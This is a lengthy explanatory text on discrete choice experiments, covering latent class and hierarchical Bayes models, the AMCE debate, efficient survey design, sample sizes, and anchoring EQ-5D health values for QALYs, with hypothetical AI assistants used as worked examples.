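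Weights can also be correlated. Hess and Train mention anglers who care more than average about both the number of fish at a site and its scenery, and Alpine hikers who want both warming huts and easier trails. Ignoring these correlations can make willingness to pay appear to vary more or less than it does. Most applications nevertheless treat each weight separately, according to Choice Modelling Academy's course slides, *Day 2 Session 2 B Mixed Logit* (2025). One reason is that ten weights have 45 correlations between them, which is a lot to estimate from a few hundred respondents. Leaving out correlations can be harmless. Hess and Train cite tests on ten data sets in which simpler models were often good enough, but the best simplification varied across data sets, so researchers have to test simplifications on their own data.

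### Latent classes

A latent class model replaces the continuous distribution with a few groups, each with its own weights. For two classes, the probability of a person's choices is

P(choices) = π₁ × [product of logit probabilities with β₁] + π₂ × [product of logit probabilities with β₂]

where π₁ and π₂ are the shares of the two classes in the population. The model suits the cautious and impatient users better than a normal distribution, which would put most people in the middle, where there is nobody. Researchers can also let the shares depend on characteristics such as age, to learn who tends to be cautious.

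The researcher can't observe which class a respondent belongs to, but can estimate the probability from her choices. If the two classes are equally large and, at equal prices, she picks the assistant that asks five times out of ten, the probability that she belongs to the cautious class is 50%. It rises to 95% if she picks that assistant six times, and to above 99.9% if she picks it eight times. The model estimates the size of each class but doesn't identify its members, so it is slightly misleading to say that "half the respondents belong to the cautious class".

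The researcher has to choose the number of classes. She usually fits models with one class, two classes and so on. The log likelihood can't get worse as classes are added, because a larger model can always copy a smaller one, so researchers use measures that penalise extra parameters. Two common ones are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

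BIC = −2 ln L + k × ln N

where k is the number of parameters and N is the sample size. Lower values are better. With 300 respondents and three weights per class, the results might look like this (the log likelihoods are invented):

| Classes | Parameters | Log likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1,900 | 3,806 | 3,817 |
| 2 | 7 | −1,780 | 3,574 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 11 | −1,762 | 3,546 | 3,587 |
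| 4 | 15 | −1,756 | 3,542 | 3,598 |

The AIC is best with four classes and the BIC with three, because the BIC has a larger penalty per parameter. Researchers also check whether the classes make sense and whether any are very small. Unlike the ordinary logit, the model can have several peaks in its likelihood, so researchers should run the search from different starting points and check whether it finds the same classes.

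The number of classes is therefore partly a matter of judgment. Even if tastes vary smoothly, a latent class model will divide people into groups, and a larger sample will tend to support more of them. Findings such as the four groups of users in an experiment on AI ethics may partly reflect the choice of model and the sample size.

### Estimates for individuals

Companies and doctors may want to know what a particular person prefers, but ten choices alone are usually too few to estimate that person's weights.

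Hierarchical Bayes estimation combines her choices with what the rest of the sample suggests about people in general. It has two levels. At the upper level, weights follow a distribution across the population, and at the lower level each person chooses according to her own weights. The probability of a person's weights given her choices is then proportional to

[L₁(β) × … × L_T(β)] × f(β | θ)

Suppose the weight on asking is normally distributed across people, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. Before we see a person's choices, the best guess for her weight is 0.8. After five tasks with equal prices, the estimate rises to about 1.7 if she always picks the assistant that asks, and falls to about −0.8 if she never does.

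The researcher doesn't know the population distribution either, so the computer estimates it together with each person's weights. It draws weights for each person given a guess about the population, then draws a new population mean and spread given everybody's weights, and repeats this thousands of times. After discarding the early rounds, it averages each person's remaining draws to estimate her weights. Hess and Train recommend Bayesian methods for models with many parameters because including all the correlations between weights doesn't slow these methods down.

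The assumed population distribution most affects the estimates for people whose choices reveal the least about their preferences. Louviere, Street and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling the Choices of Individual Decision-Makers by Combining Efficient Choice Experiment Designs*, call relying on such a distribution a "top-down" approach and warn that its results will be biased if the distribution is wrong. They prefer to collect enough data to fit a separate logit for each person. Pihlens and Louviere once showed a single person several thousand pairs of options to model that person's colour choices. A more practical way to collect enough data is to ask for the best and the worst option in each task, which reveals more than asking for the best alone. With the right distribution and enough choices per person, the results of the two approaches should agree.

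### Do two groups differ in taste or in scale?

When researchers compare two observable groups, such as patients and doctors, the raw weights mix tastes with scale. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a two-step test for this problem. If the groups differ only in scale, each weight in one group should be the same multiple of the corresponding weight in the other.

To check this, the researcher fits a separate logit to each group and adds the two log likelihoods. She then fits a joint model in which both groups have the same weights, except that a single factor multiplies all the weights of one group. Twice the drop in log likelihood measures how much worse the joint model fits. Together, the separate models have 2K parameters, where K is the number of weights, and the joint model has K + 1. If the groups share the same tastes, the statistic therefore follows a chi-squared distribution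 with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose there are three weights, and the log likelihoods are −1,150.7 for the separate models together and −1,152.1 for the joint model. The statistic is 2.8, below the 5% threshold of 5.99, so the data are compatible with equal tastes. The researcher can then remove the extra factor to test whether the scales are equal. If the log likelihood falls to −1,158.4, the new statistic is 12.6, above the threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom, and she concludes that the groups differ in scale. If the first test had rejected equal tastes, she could not have compared scales, because the groups would have had no common set of weights.

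Passing the test doesn't prove that one group answers more erratically, since its members may care less about every attribute. With a small sample, the test may also fail to detect a difference in tastes.

### Can a model separate scale from taste within a group?

Around 2010, several researchers tried to estimate how scale varies from person to person. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, took up the argument that much of the apparent variation in tastes is really variation in scale, because some consumers just choose more randomly. In their model, a person's weights are

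βₙ = σₙ × αₙ

where σₙ is a single number for the person's scale and αₙ holds her tastes. A simpler version gives everyone the same tastes, so that only σₙ varies. They compared these models with the mixed logit on ten data sets. Greene and Hensher (2010), in *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?*, made a similar case for modelling both kinds of variation.

Hess and Train reply that no such model can separate σₙ from αₙ, because choices depend only on their product. If scale varies, all of a person's weights are large or small together. This is one kind of correlation between weights, and a mixed logit that lets all the weights correlate already allows for it.

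When people choose energy-efficient appliances, for example, those who respond to rebates may also respond to cheap loans, which raises the correlation between the two weights. But people who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation. Differences in scale would raise it again. An estimated correlation of 0.3 would be the net effect of all three, and researchers can't tell from the data how much each contributes.

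In its usual form, the generalized model has only one parameter for all correlation between weights. This parameter is often statistically significant, but it captures correlation from any source, not only scale. Neither its significance nor a better fit than a model without correlations therefore shows that scale differs between people. If researchers also allow tastes to be correlated, the model separates scale from taste by the assumed shape of each distribution, such as lognormal for scale and normal for taste. Hess and Train make the same objection to latent class models that add differences in scale within each class.

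The reply seems correct, since it follows from the formula. The generalized model can still be useful for prediction. But if the restricted model fits as well as the full mixed logit, a researcher can only say that the pattern of correlations looks like what scale differences alone would produce.

The same problem arises when a latent class has weights near zero on everything. Its members may not care about these attributes, or they may be ticking boxes at random. Some researchers include a class with all weights set to zero to catch careless respondents, but people who don't care about the attributes will end up there too. Repeating a question doesn't separate the indifferent from the careless, because an indifferent person has no reason to give the same answer twice. One large weight would help, because people who ignore accuracy and asking but consistently pick the cheaper assistant are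 at least reading the prices.

### The average marginal component effect

Political scientists mostly avoid these models and report a quantity that Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced. The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the average change in the probability that a profile is chosen when one attribute changes and the others are randomised. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) gives a definition that amounts to

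AMCE = average over a of [P(chosen | new level, a) − P(chosen | old level, a)]

where a stands for the profile's other attributes. The probabilities already average over respondents and over the competing profiles.

With fully randomised profiles, researchers can estimate the AMCE by subtraction, without a logit formula or any assumption about the random part of utility. If respondents choose 58% of the assistants that ask and 42% of those that don't, the AMCE of asking is +0.16. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) describes a well-known application in which Hainmueller and Hopkins showed 1,407 American adults five pairs of immigrants each and asked which immigrant in each pair they would rather admit. The AMCE for a country of origin is the change in an immigrant's chance of being picked when she comes from that country instead of Germany.

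An AMCE is measured in probability and a preference weight in utility, so the AMCE can change while the weight stays the same. Suppose everybody puts a weight of 0.8 on asking. If the assistants differ in nothing else and half of them ask, the AMCE is 0.19. If other attributes usually create a utility gap of 4 in one direction or the other, those attributes decide most choices and the AMCE drops below 0.02, although the weight on asking is still 0.8. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai therefore stress the distribution of profiles over which the AMCE averages. An AMCE from a survey full of unrealistic profiles may not apply to the real market.

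### Does a positive effect mean that most people approve?

The AMCE also averages over people, which can give surprising results. Suppose profiles have two yes/no attributes, X and Y, and all four combinations are equally likely. Three people choose whichever profile has Y, and if the profiles tie on Y, they choose the one without X. The other two choose whichever profile has X, and if the profiles tie on X, they choose the one with Y. When the profiles are identical, people choose each one half the time.

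| | Chance of being chosen with X | Chance without X | Effect of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three people who decide on Y | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.25 |
| Each of the two people who decide on X | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.50 |
| Average of all five | 0.525 | 0.475 | +0.05 |

For the three people, X matters only when the profiles tie on Y, so having X lowers a profile's chance of being chosen by 0.25. For the other two, X decides every choice in which the profiles differ on it, so having X raises the chance by 0.50. The average effect is (3 × −0.25 + 2 × 0.50)/5 = +0.05, even though three of the five people would rather not have X.

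Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that the AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even if every respondent is perfectly rational. They therefore object to political scientists' frequent use of the AMCE as evidence of what a majority wants.

Defenders of the AMCE accept this but deny that it is a flaw. Any average effect combines how many people gain with how much they gain, and a medicine can have a positive average effect even if most patients get only its side effects. They also argue that a majority preference on a single attribute is weak evidence about elections. Nearly all voters might prefer a right-handed candidate to an otherwise identical left-handed one, but hardly anyone votes on that basis. The AMCE would be close to zero, which roughly reflects how little handedness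 affects votes.

They argue that the AMCE measures the effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected vote share, if the survey matches the real voters and candidates. They reviewed 82 articles on voting and found that 87% used vote shares or individual votes as a key outcome.

Candidates with a given feature can average more than half the vote and still lose most of their elections. If X and Y describe candidates and the five people are the voters, there are four possible contests between a candidate with X and one without. The candidate with X wins 5–0 if she has Y and her opponent doesn't, and loses 2–3 in the other three contests. Her average vote share is 55%, but she loses three of the four elections.

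The AMCE's defenders agree that researchers shouldn't read it as a chance of winning or as the share of people who like an attribute. Both of those are harder to estimate than the AMCE. With eight yes/no attributes, there are more than 16,000 possible contests between a candidate with attribute X and one without it, so 1,000 respondents with 20 tasks each would provide little more than one answer per contest. To estimate the chance of winning, researchers can use a model of how the attributes combine to estimate the missing contests. To estimate the share of people who prefer X, they would have to infer each person's preference from a handful of answers, and the defenders suggest asking people directly instead.

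Ganter (2023), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, thinks the dispute mixes up two uses of these surveys, describing what people prefer and measuring how an attribute changes a profile's chance of selection. He looked for published studies with a question purely about selection and found none, which weakens the defence based on vote shares. To describe preferences, he proposes a different measure, the average component preference. But this measure also combines the direction of preferences with their strength, so it doesn't show what the majority wants either.

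Neither side disputes the arithmetic, and an ordinary logit fitted to the five people's choices would also give X a positive weight. To find what the majority prefers, researchers need to estimate each person's preferences separately, which takes more answers from each of them. In *Estimating and Using Individual Marginal Component Effects from Conjoint Experiments*, Zhirkov proposes a way to do this by changing some of the usual design, and tries it on a partial replication of the immigration survey. With enough tasks per person, the estimates would be near −0.25 for three of the five people and near +0.50 for the other two.

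## How the choice tasks are constructed

A model can only estimate weights that people can reveal through the choice tasks. Before collecting answers, researchers have to choose the attributes and levels, decide whether respondents may reject every option, and select a small number of tasks from all the possible ones.

### Finding the attributes

Researchers usually gather candidate attributes from earlier studies, experts, and interviews or focus groups with people like those who will take the survey. They then shorten the list and test the wording. The *Supplementary material* to the 2024 reporting checklist by Ride, Goranitis and colleagues reproduces the plan of a thorough study on the value of health gains. The study's researchers reviewed the literature, held focus groups with 24 members of the public and interviewed 12 decision makers. They also piloted the survey with 300 people and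 held 20 face-to-face interviews before the final survey of 1,000.

Most studies do much less. Trapero-Bertran, Rodríguez-Martín and López-Bastida (2019), in *What attributes should be included in a discrete choice experiment*, reviewed 72 studies of health technologies and found that only about a quarter based their attributes on qualitative work with the target population. Sabin, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Stated preferences in the Iranian health system*, reviewed 30 studies, of which 25 used earlier literature and 24 used experts, but only five used interviews and four focus groups. Experts can easily miss something that matters to users. For example, the developers of an AI assistant might list speed and accuracy but overlook that some people would hate to dictate messages aloud in an open-plan office.

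The 72 studies had between 2 and 12 attributes, with an average of 5.7. More attributes make a task harder to read and the answers more erratic, but leaving out an important one can bias the weights of the others.

### When an important attribute is missing

If the survey leaves out an attribute, respondents may guess it from the ones they can see. Suppose the survey on AI assistants doesn't mention privacy, and respondents suspect that a free assistant makes its money by selling their data. As before, each pound of monthly price has a weight of −0.05 and asking first has a weight of 0.8, so a free assistant should be worth 1.0 more than one that costs £20 a month. If the suspicion lowers the free assistant's value by 0.6, the choices will show a difference of only 0.4. The researcher would then estimate a price weight of −0.02 per pound and conclude that people would pay £40 a month for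 an assistant that asks first, when the correct figure is £16.

Neither randomising the price nor using a larger sample removes the bias, because respondents' suspicion that an assistant sells their data changes with its price. Researchers can instead make privacy an attribute, or tell respondents that none of the assistants share their data. Lancsar and Louviere (2008), in *Conducting Discrete Choice Experiments to Inform Healthcare Decision Making*, advise researchers to include the attributes that matter to most respondents, and to check in a pilot whether people are thinking about others. If free assistants do sell data, the biased price weight might forecast sales better, but it would still be wrong as a measure of how much people mind paying.

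### Choosing the levels

An attribute's levels should be far enough apart that people notice the difference, but still believable. The range of prices needs particular care because researchers divide by the price weight to get willingness to pay. Lancsar and Louviere cite two experiments on the choice of prices, with conflicting results. In 2003, Skjoldborg and Gyrd-Hansen found that a different set of prices changed the estimated trade-offs, although the change also compromised their experimental design. In 2005, Hanley and colleagues found no significant effect after allowing for differences in scale.

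Researchers can only fit a straight line to an attribute with two levels, so they need at least three to check whether the effect is curved. Many people struggle with probabilities, so describing a level as "5 out of 100 answers are wrong" may be clearer than "5%".

Some combinations of attribute levels make no sense, such as an assistant that has no access to the user's accounts but asks before acting on them. Researchers can merge the two attributes into one with three levels (no access, asks first, acts alone), but then they can't separate their effects. They can also exclude the impossible profiles, which usually makes the estimates less precise.

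### Letting people refuse

Of the 30 Iranian studies, 28 had no opt-out. When researchers include one, its meaning has to be clear. Respondents might take "neither" to mean doing without an assistant or keeping the one they already have. Lancsar and Louviere suggest a "report card" on which respondents describe their current product using the survey's attributes. The researcher can then include that product in the model as another profile.

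Opt-outs make the estimates somewhat less precise, since a respondent who picks "neither" doesn't reveal whether she prefers A or B. In each task, some researchers therefore ask first which assistant she prefers and then whether she would take it.

### Choosing which pairs to show

The 18 possible AI assistants make 153 pairs, and with three assistants per task there would be 816 possible tasks.

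The simplest way to choose the tasks is full randomisation, which is common in political science. A computer draws new profiles for every respondent, so in a large sample the attributes are almost uncorrelated and researchers can estimate any interaction between them. But many random tasks provide little information because one option is dominated, meaning that it is worse on at least one attribute and better on none. If everyone prefers fewer errors, lower prices and an assistant that asks, 90 of the 153 pairs contain a dominated option. The share falls with more attributes, to 17% with six attributes of three levels each.

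Another approach is an orthogonal design, a fixed set of profiles in which the attributes are uncorrelated. If each attribute of the AI assistant had only two levels, there would be eight profiles, and these four would form an orthogonal design:

| Wrong answers | Asks first | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Yes | £20 |
| 2% | No | £0 |
| 10% | Yes | £0 |
| 10% | No | £20 |

Any two columns contain each of their four combinations once, but the design works only if utility is additive. If people care more about being asked when the assistant makes many mistakes, the third profile becomes more attractive. The price is low exactly when the assistant has one of the two good features but not both, so this extra appeal raises the estimated weight on price above its true value.

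Lancsar and Louviere write that health researchers have typically used small designs of this kind, and that the assumption of additive utility is convenient but rarely correct. They recommend designs large enough to estimate the interaction between every pair of attributes. Of the 72 studies in the 2019 review, 31 measured only the separate effects of attributes, and another seven also measured interactions between pairs.

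### How much a task reveals

ChoiceMetrics' *Ngene User Manual* (2024), the guide to a program for designing choice experiments, explains why many researchers have moved away from orthogonal designs. Orthogonality is useful in linear models, but choice models aren't linear. The precision of their estimates depends on the differences between the options in each task and on how likely people are to choose each one.

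In a task with two options, let p be the probability that a respondent picks the first. If the utility of that option rises slightly, p rises by p(1 − p) times that amount. The variance of a single answer is also p(1 − p). The information in an answer is the square of that factor divided by the variance, which equals p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the split is 50/50 but only 0.09 when it is 90/10, so it takes about 2.8 tasks with a 90/10 split to learn as much as from one 50/50 task with the same differences in attributes.

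To combine several tasks, researchers calculate an information matrix. Its entry for attributes k and l is

I(k, l) = sum over tasks of p(1 − p) × d(k) × d(l)

where d(k) is the difference between the two options on attribute k. The inverse of this matrix is the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, Ω, which has the squared standard errors on its diagonal. The D-error turns it into a single number:

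D-error = det(Ω)^(1/K)

Here K is the number of weights, and det(Ω), the determinant of Ω, measures the joint uncertainty about all of them. Researchers usually calculate the D-error for one respondent. Doubling the number of respondents halves the D-error of the whole sample, so a design with half the D-error per respondent needs half as many people to reach the same precision.

Suppose a survey has only two tasks. In both, assistant A gets 5% of its answers wrong and B gets 10% wrong, and the two are equal in everything else except price. In one task A costs £20 and B is free, and in the other A is free and B costs £20. With a weight of −0.2 per percentage point of errors, A's accuracy is worth 1.0, which is also the value of £20. People therefore split 50/50 when A is the expensive one, and 88% choose A when it is free. If we measure errors in steps of five points and price in steps of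 £10, the information matrix is

| | Accuracy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.355 | 0.290 |
| Price | 0.290 | 1.420 |

Its determinant is 0.42, so the D-error is 1/√0.42 = 1.54.

If people didn't care about either attribute, choices in both tasks would split 50/50, the off-diagonal entries would be zero, and the D-error would be 1.0. With the actual weights, the two estimates have a correlation of −0.41, even though the differences in accuracy and price are orthogonal.

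### Designing with weights one doesn't know yet

The D-error depends on the weights that the survey is supposed to estimate, so researchers calculate it using prior values, which are guesses based on earlier studies or a pilot. Some set all the priors to zero, which amounts to designing the survey for people who choose at random. Wrong priors make the estimates less precise but don't bias them, provided the model is otherwise correct.

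A Bayesian design takes the uncertainty about the priors into account by averaging the D-error over a range of plausible weights. Suppose the researcher thinks that the weights in the example could just as well be twice as large. She could keep both tasks, or reduce the price of B from £20 to £10 in the task where A is free:

| Price of B when A is free | D-error with the assumed weights | D-error with weights twice as large | Average |
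|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | 1.54 | 3.76 | 2.65 |
| £10 | 1.73 | 3.14 | 2.43 |

The £20 price difference is better if the guessed weights are right. If the true weights are twice as large, though, 98% of people would choose the free assistant over the £20 one, so the task would provide very little information about their preferences. The £10 difference is better on average.

A design can also be efficient for one model and less efficient for another. ChoiceMetrics warns that researchers who add interactions or switch to a mixed logit after collecting the data may find that their design doesn't suit the new model.

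Efficient designs have become more common. In the 2019 review of papers from 2008 to 2015, 55% of studies used orthogonal arrays and 14% used D-efficient methods, while 14 of the 30 Iranian studies used an efficient design. The practical benefit is less certain. *Experimental design issues in choice-based conjoint applied to patient choice in healthcare* describes a randomised trial by Kinter and colleagues in patients with schizophrenia, which found no overall difference between the weights from an orthogonal and a D-efficient design. This eases concern about bias, but one design may need far more respondents than another even if both give the same weights on average.

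### Efficient questions and answerable ones

The D-error is calculated on the assumption that people choose as the logit model predicts. In the example, the model predicts that 12% of respondents will choose an assistant that costs £20 and makes twice as many mistakes as a free one. If everyone reads carefully, nobody will choose it, and the task will provide no information about how much accuracy is worth in money. Researchers therefore have to look for dominated options like this one themselves or set the software to exclude them.

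Tasks in which the options are almost equally attractive have the highest value of p(1 − p), but people may find them hard and answer more randomly. Lancsar and Louviere cite evidence that such tasks increase the random part of utility, as do more attributes, more options and more tasks. The extra randomness can easily cancel out the gain in efficiency. If a design needs a third fewer respondents in theory, an 18% drop in the scale would remove that advantage.

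Level overlap makes tasks easier by giving both options the same level of some attributes, so respondents have fewer differences to compare. Jonker and colleagues, cited by Ride and colleagues, found that overlap and colour coding can reduce task complexity and dropouts and make answers more consistent. However, a task provides no information about the separate effect of an attribute whose level is the same in both options. Minimising overlap also has a drawback, because Lancsar and Louviere note that it makes interactions impossible to estimate.

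Another way is blocking, in which researchers divide the tasks among several versions of the survey, called blocks, and randomly assign each respondent to one. For example, a design with three attributes of four levels and two of two levels has 256 combinations, which researchers could divide into 16 blocks of 16 choice tasks. A survey on genetic testing for children, which Ride and colleagues use as an example, combined these methods, with 72 tasks in six blocks of 12 and three attributes that overlapped in every task. Attributes may still be correlated within a block, so Lancsar and Louviere advise checking whether the results differ between blocks.

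Researchers then test the survey in a pilot. They often ask people to think aloud while they answer, which can reveal that someone misunderstood a level or made a guess about privacy, when their choices alone would not. A larger pilot also provides better priors. In another of Ride and colleagues' examples, the researchers updated their design after a pilot with 200 respondents per sample. But 42% of the studies in the 2019 review and 14 of the 30 Iranian studies had no pilot to inform the questionnaire.

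### How many people to ask

The most widely used rule for the sample size, according to *Eliciting psychiatric nurses' preferences for workplace violence prevention*, comes from Johnson and Orme:

N ≥ 500 × c / (t × a)

Here c is the largest number of levels of any attribute, t is the number of tasks per person and a is the number of profiles per task. With three levels, ten tasks and two profiles, the survey needs 500 × 3 / (10 × 2) = 75 people. Each level of a three-level attribute then appears about 500 times across the survey, because 75 × 10 × 2 / 3 = 500.

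This is only a rule of thumb because it ignores the size of the weights and the quality of the design. It gives the same sample size of 75 people whether a preference is strong or barely detectable. It also ignores the extra respondents needed to compare groups. In *Differentiated Care Preferences of Stable Patients on Antiretroviral Therapy in Zambia*, the rule gave a sample size of 107, but the researchers aimed for 300 to 500 because they wanted to draw conclusions about a larger population. Lancsar and Louviere's own rule is that researchers rarely need more than 20 respondents per version of the survey, unless they want to analyse differences between people in detail.

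A better calculation uses the standard errors that the researcher expects from the design:

N = [(1.96 + 0.84) × s / w]²

where w is the expected weight and s is the standard error it would have if only one person took the survey, which is the square root of its entry on the diagonal of Ω. The number 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If s is 1.4, the survey needs about 24 people to detect a weight of 0.8, 96 for a weight of 0.4 and 384 for a weight of 0.2.

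*Sample Size Requirements for Discrete-Choice Experiments in Healthcare* (de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues, 2015) explains how to calculate sample sizes from the power of such tests. The calculation requires a nonzero prior value for each weight, and it underestimates the sample needed if the standard errors aren't clustered by respondent. Only two of the 30 Iranian studies used de Bekker-Grob's formula, while seven used Orme's and ten reported no calculation.

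### What researchers should report

Readers often can't tell how researchers made these decisions. Of the 72 studies in the 2019 review, only ten gave even partial access to the questionnaire, and 18 didn't explain how they created the choice tasks. To improve reporting, Ride, Goranitis and colleagues developed the DIRECT checklist, published in *A Reporting Checklist for Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (2024). They collected 313 possible items from earlier guidance, reduced them to 48, and had 45 experts rate these in two rounds. The final checklist has 26 items.

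Authors who follow the checklist describe the real decision the survey imitates, how they found the attributes, and whether respondents could opt out. They report the type of design, the effects it can identify, the number of tasks and blocks, and what they changed after the pilot. They also include a sample task and explain how they chose the sample size, which respondents they excluded, and why they used a particular model. Finally, they report model fit, calculations such as willingness to pay, and the uncertainty in the results.

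A study can meet all 26 items and still be badly designed, since the checklist is only meant to give readers the information they need to judge the design. Ride and colleagues dropped an item on reporting which attributes the researchers had considered and rejected, because the experts rated it low. A reader may therefore notice that a survey doesn't mention privacy but may not learn whether the researchers considered it. Ride and colleagues also dropped an item on whether researchers had checked that the design could separate the effects. Authors still have to state which effects the design identifies, but only 10 of the 27 studies in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* did so.

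### Generated text and pictures

Most surveys show profiles as tables. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) presents a free survey platform that can turn each profile into a short text or a picture instead. The researcher writes a general prompt, the platform adds the attribute levels, and a language or image model generates the text or picture.

Brauner ran a choice experiment with 55 people in the United Kingdom, who each saw eight pairs of drawings of care robots and chose one robot from each pair. The robots differed in design style, size, way of moving and the room they were in. Size had the highest relative importance, at 41%, and people liked medium-sized robots best.

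Pictures are useful for attributes that are hard to put into words, such as style, and they let people judge a robot as a whole. Researchers could already commission drawings or write scenarios by hand, but doing so for dozens of profiles was slow and expensive.

A picture always contains details that the researcher didn't choose. A table can leave out a robot's facial expression, but a drawing of the robot's face has to show one. If an image model tends to give large robots sterner faces, the weight for size will partly measure how people feel about stern faces. This resembles the problem of missing attributes, except that the image model fills the gap instead of the respondent.

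In Brauner's study, everyone who saw a given profile saw the same picture, so a larger sample wouldn't have averaged out that picture's oddities. Brauner suggests generating several pictures per profile and assigning them at random. That would help with accidental flaws, but not if nearly all the large robots were pictured with stern faces. The platform offers only forced choices, and it has no automatic check that a picture matches its profile, so researchers have to inspect each one.

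Participants rated the pictures an average of 4.6 out of 5 for usefulness, but 4.0 for how well they could imagine the technology in their own lives. Brauner treats the estimates as exploratory. All 55 participants saw pictures, so the study can't show whether a table would have produced different weights.

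## Surveys that value health outcomes

Health economists also use choice experiments to assign numerical values to health. Some countries use these values to decide which medicines to pay for. A survey for this purpose needs a zero point, which the survey on AI assistants did not need.

### QALYs and the EQ-5D

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a value for the person's health during that year. Full health has the value 1, dead has the value 0, and states that people consider worse than dead have negative values. Ten years at 0.6 make 6 QALYs. A treatment that raises the value to 0.7 for those ten years adds 1 QALY, and one that extends life by two years at 0.6 adds 1.2 QALYs.

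With this common unit, a health service can compare treatments that have very different benefits. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issues guidance to the health service in England on which treatments to use. It calculates the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) by dividing the extra cost of a new treatment by the extra QALYs. If the two treatments above each cost £30,000 more than current care, their ratios are £30,000 and £25,000 per QALY. In April 2026, after the government decided to raise the threshold, NICE began to judge medicines against one of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY (NICE, 2026).

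The health values usually come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire in which patients rate their problems in five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels per dimension, from no problems to extreme problems, so it can describe 3,125 (5⁵) health states. Researchers write each state as five digits. For example, 21341 means slight problems with mobility, none with self-care, moderate problems with usual activities, severe pain or discomfort, and no anxiety or depression. Full health is 11111 and the worst state is 55555.

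These answers describe a patient's health but don't give it a value. For that, researchers need a value set, which is a table or formula that assigns a value to each of the 3,125 health states. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains that the values should come from a representative sample of the public, surveyed with a choice-based method. Researchers can't ask people about every state, so they ask about some and estimate a weight for each level below "no problems", which gives four weights per dimension and 20 in total.

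### Why choices between health states have no zero

Suppose respondents only choose between pairs of health states. The researcher sets the utility of full health to 0 and estimates −1.2 for state X, −3.6 for state Y and −4.8 for the worst state. The choices show that the step from X to Y is twice as large as the step from full health to X. But none of the choices involved dying, so the utility of being dead could be anywhere:

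| Utility of being dead | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| −6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both rows fit the choices equally well, since the value is 1 minus the ratio of the state's utility loss to the loss from being dead, but they have very different consequences for a health service. Ten more years in state Y count as −2 QALYs in the first row and 4 QALYs in the second, so only the first implies that a treatment that kept people alive in that state would do harm. A cure that moves someone from Y to X is also worth twice as much per year in the first row as in the second.

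Because none of the attributes involves length of life, the weights alone can't be placed on the scale from dead to full health. Surveying more people or dividing one weight by another wouldn't solve this. Researchers need a comparison between worse health and a shorter life to convert the weights to that scale, a step they call anchoring.

### Anchoring with time trade-off

The older method of valuing health is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks the respondent to compare ten years in state X, followed by death, with a shorter life in full health. The interviewer then changes the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that happens at six years, X has a value of 6/10 = 0.6.

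That version can't produce a negative value, because nobody can live for less than zero years. In the composite time trade-off, respondents who consider a state worse than dead do a second task, comparing some number of years in full health with ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state. If a respondent finds eight years in full health just as good, then 8 = 10 + 10 × value, so the value is −0.2. The lowest possible answer, zero years in full health, gives −1.

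The simplest way to combine the two methods is to take one value from the time trade-off and rescale the choice weights to match. If respondents value the worst state at −0.6 on average, its loss of 4.8 in utility equals a loss of 1.6 on the QALY scale. One unit on the QALY scale then equals three units of utility, so X and Y have values of 0.6 and −0.2. The weakness is that all 3,125 values depend on a single number. If the average for the worst state had been −0.2, the values of X and Y would be 0.7 and 0.1.

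A hybrid model uses both kinds of answers at once. It assumes one set of health values v, which has to explain the time trade-off answers and the choices together:

time trade-off answer = v(state) + error

P(A chosen over B) = exp(θ × v(A)) / [exp(θ × v(A)) + exp(θ × v(B))]

Here θ is the scale of the choices, estimated along with the 20 weights by maximising the sum of the two log likelihoods. The trade-off answers fix the zero point, and both kinds of answers help determine how much each problem matters. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) used a hybrid model to value the EQ-5D-5L in England. Each participant completed ten time trade-off tasks and seven choice tasks. If the two kinds of answers disagree about the relative importance of, say, pain and anxiety, a hybrid model produces compromise weights that may fit neither well.

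### Duration as an attribute

Researchers can also do without the time trade-off by adding length of life to the profiles. Respondents then choose, for example, between ten years in state X and seven years in full health, both followed by death.

Simply adding a weight for each year to the weights for health would be a mistake. A person who lives for zero years is dead whatever her health would have been, so all states must have the same utility at zero years. An additive model instead makes zero years in severe pain worse than zero years in full health. The health weights therefore have to be multiplied by time:

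U = a × TIME + b × (state) × TIME

Here a is the utility of a year in full health and b is the change in that utility when the year is spent in the state. (For simplicity, b covers the whole state. In practice it is a sum of weights for the state's levels, and U also has a random part.)

To find the state's value, the researcher asks how many years t in full health are as good as T years in the state:

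a × t = (a + b) × T

t/T = 1 + b/a

This ratio is the answer the respondent would give in a time trade-off, but the researcher calculates it from choices. With a = 0.30 and b = −0.12, the value is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With the same a and b = −0.36, the value is −0.2, which means that the state is worse than dead and each additional year in it makes the person worse off. In a choice between ten years in the first state and seven in full health, the utilities are 1.8 and 2.1, so the logit model predicts that 57% will choose the seven years in full health.

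The calculation works like willingness to pay, with a healthy year in place of a pound, and it has the same weakness when a is close to zero.

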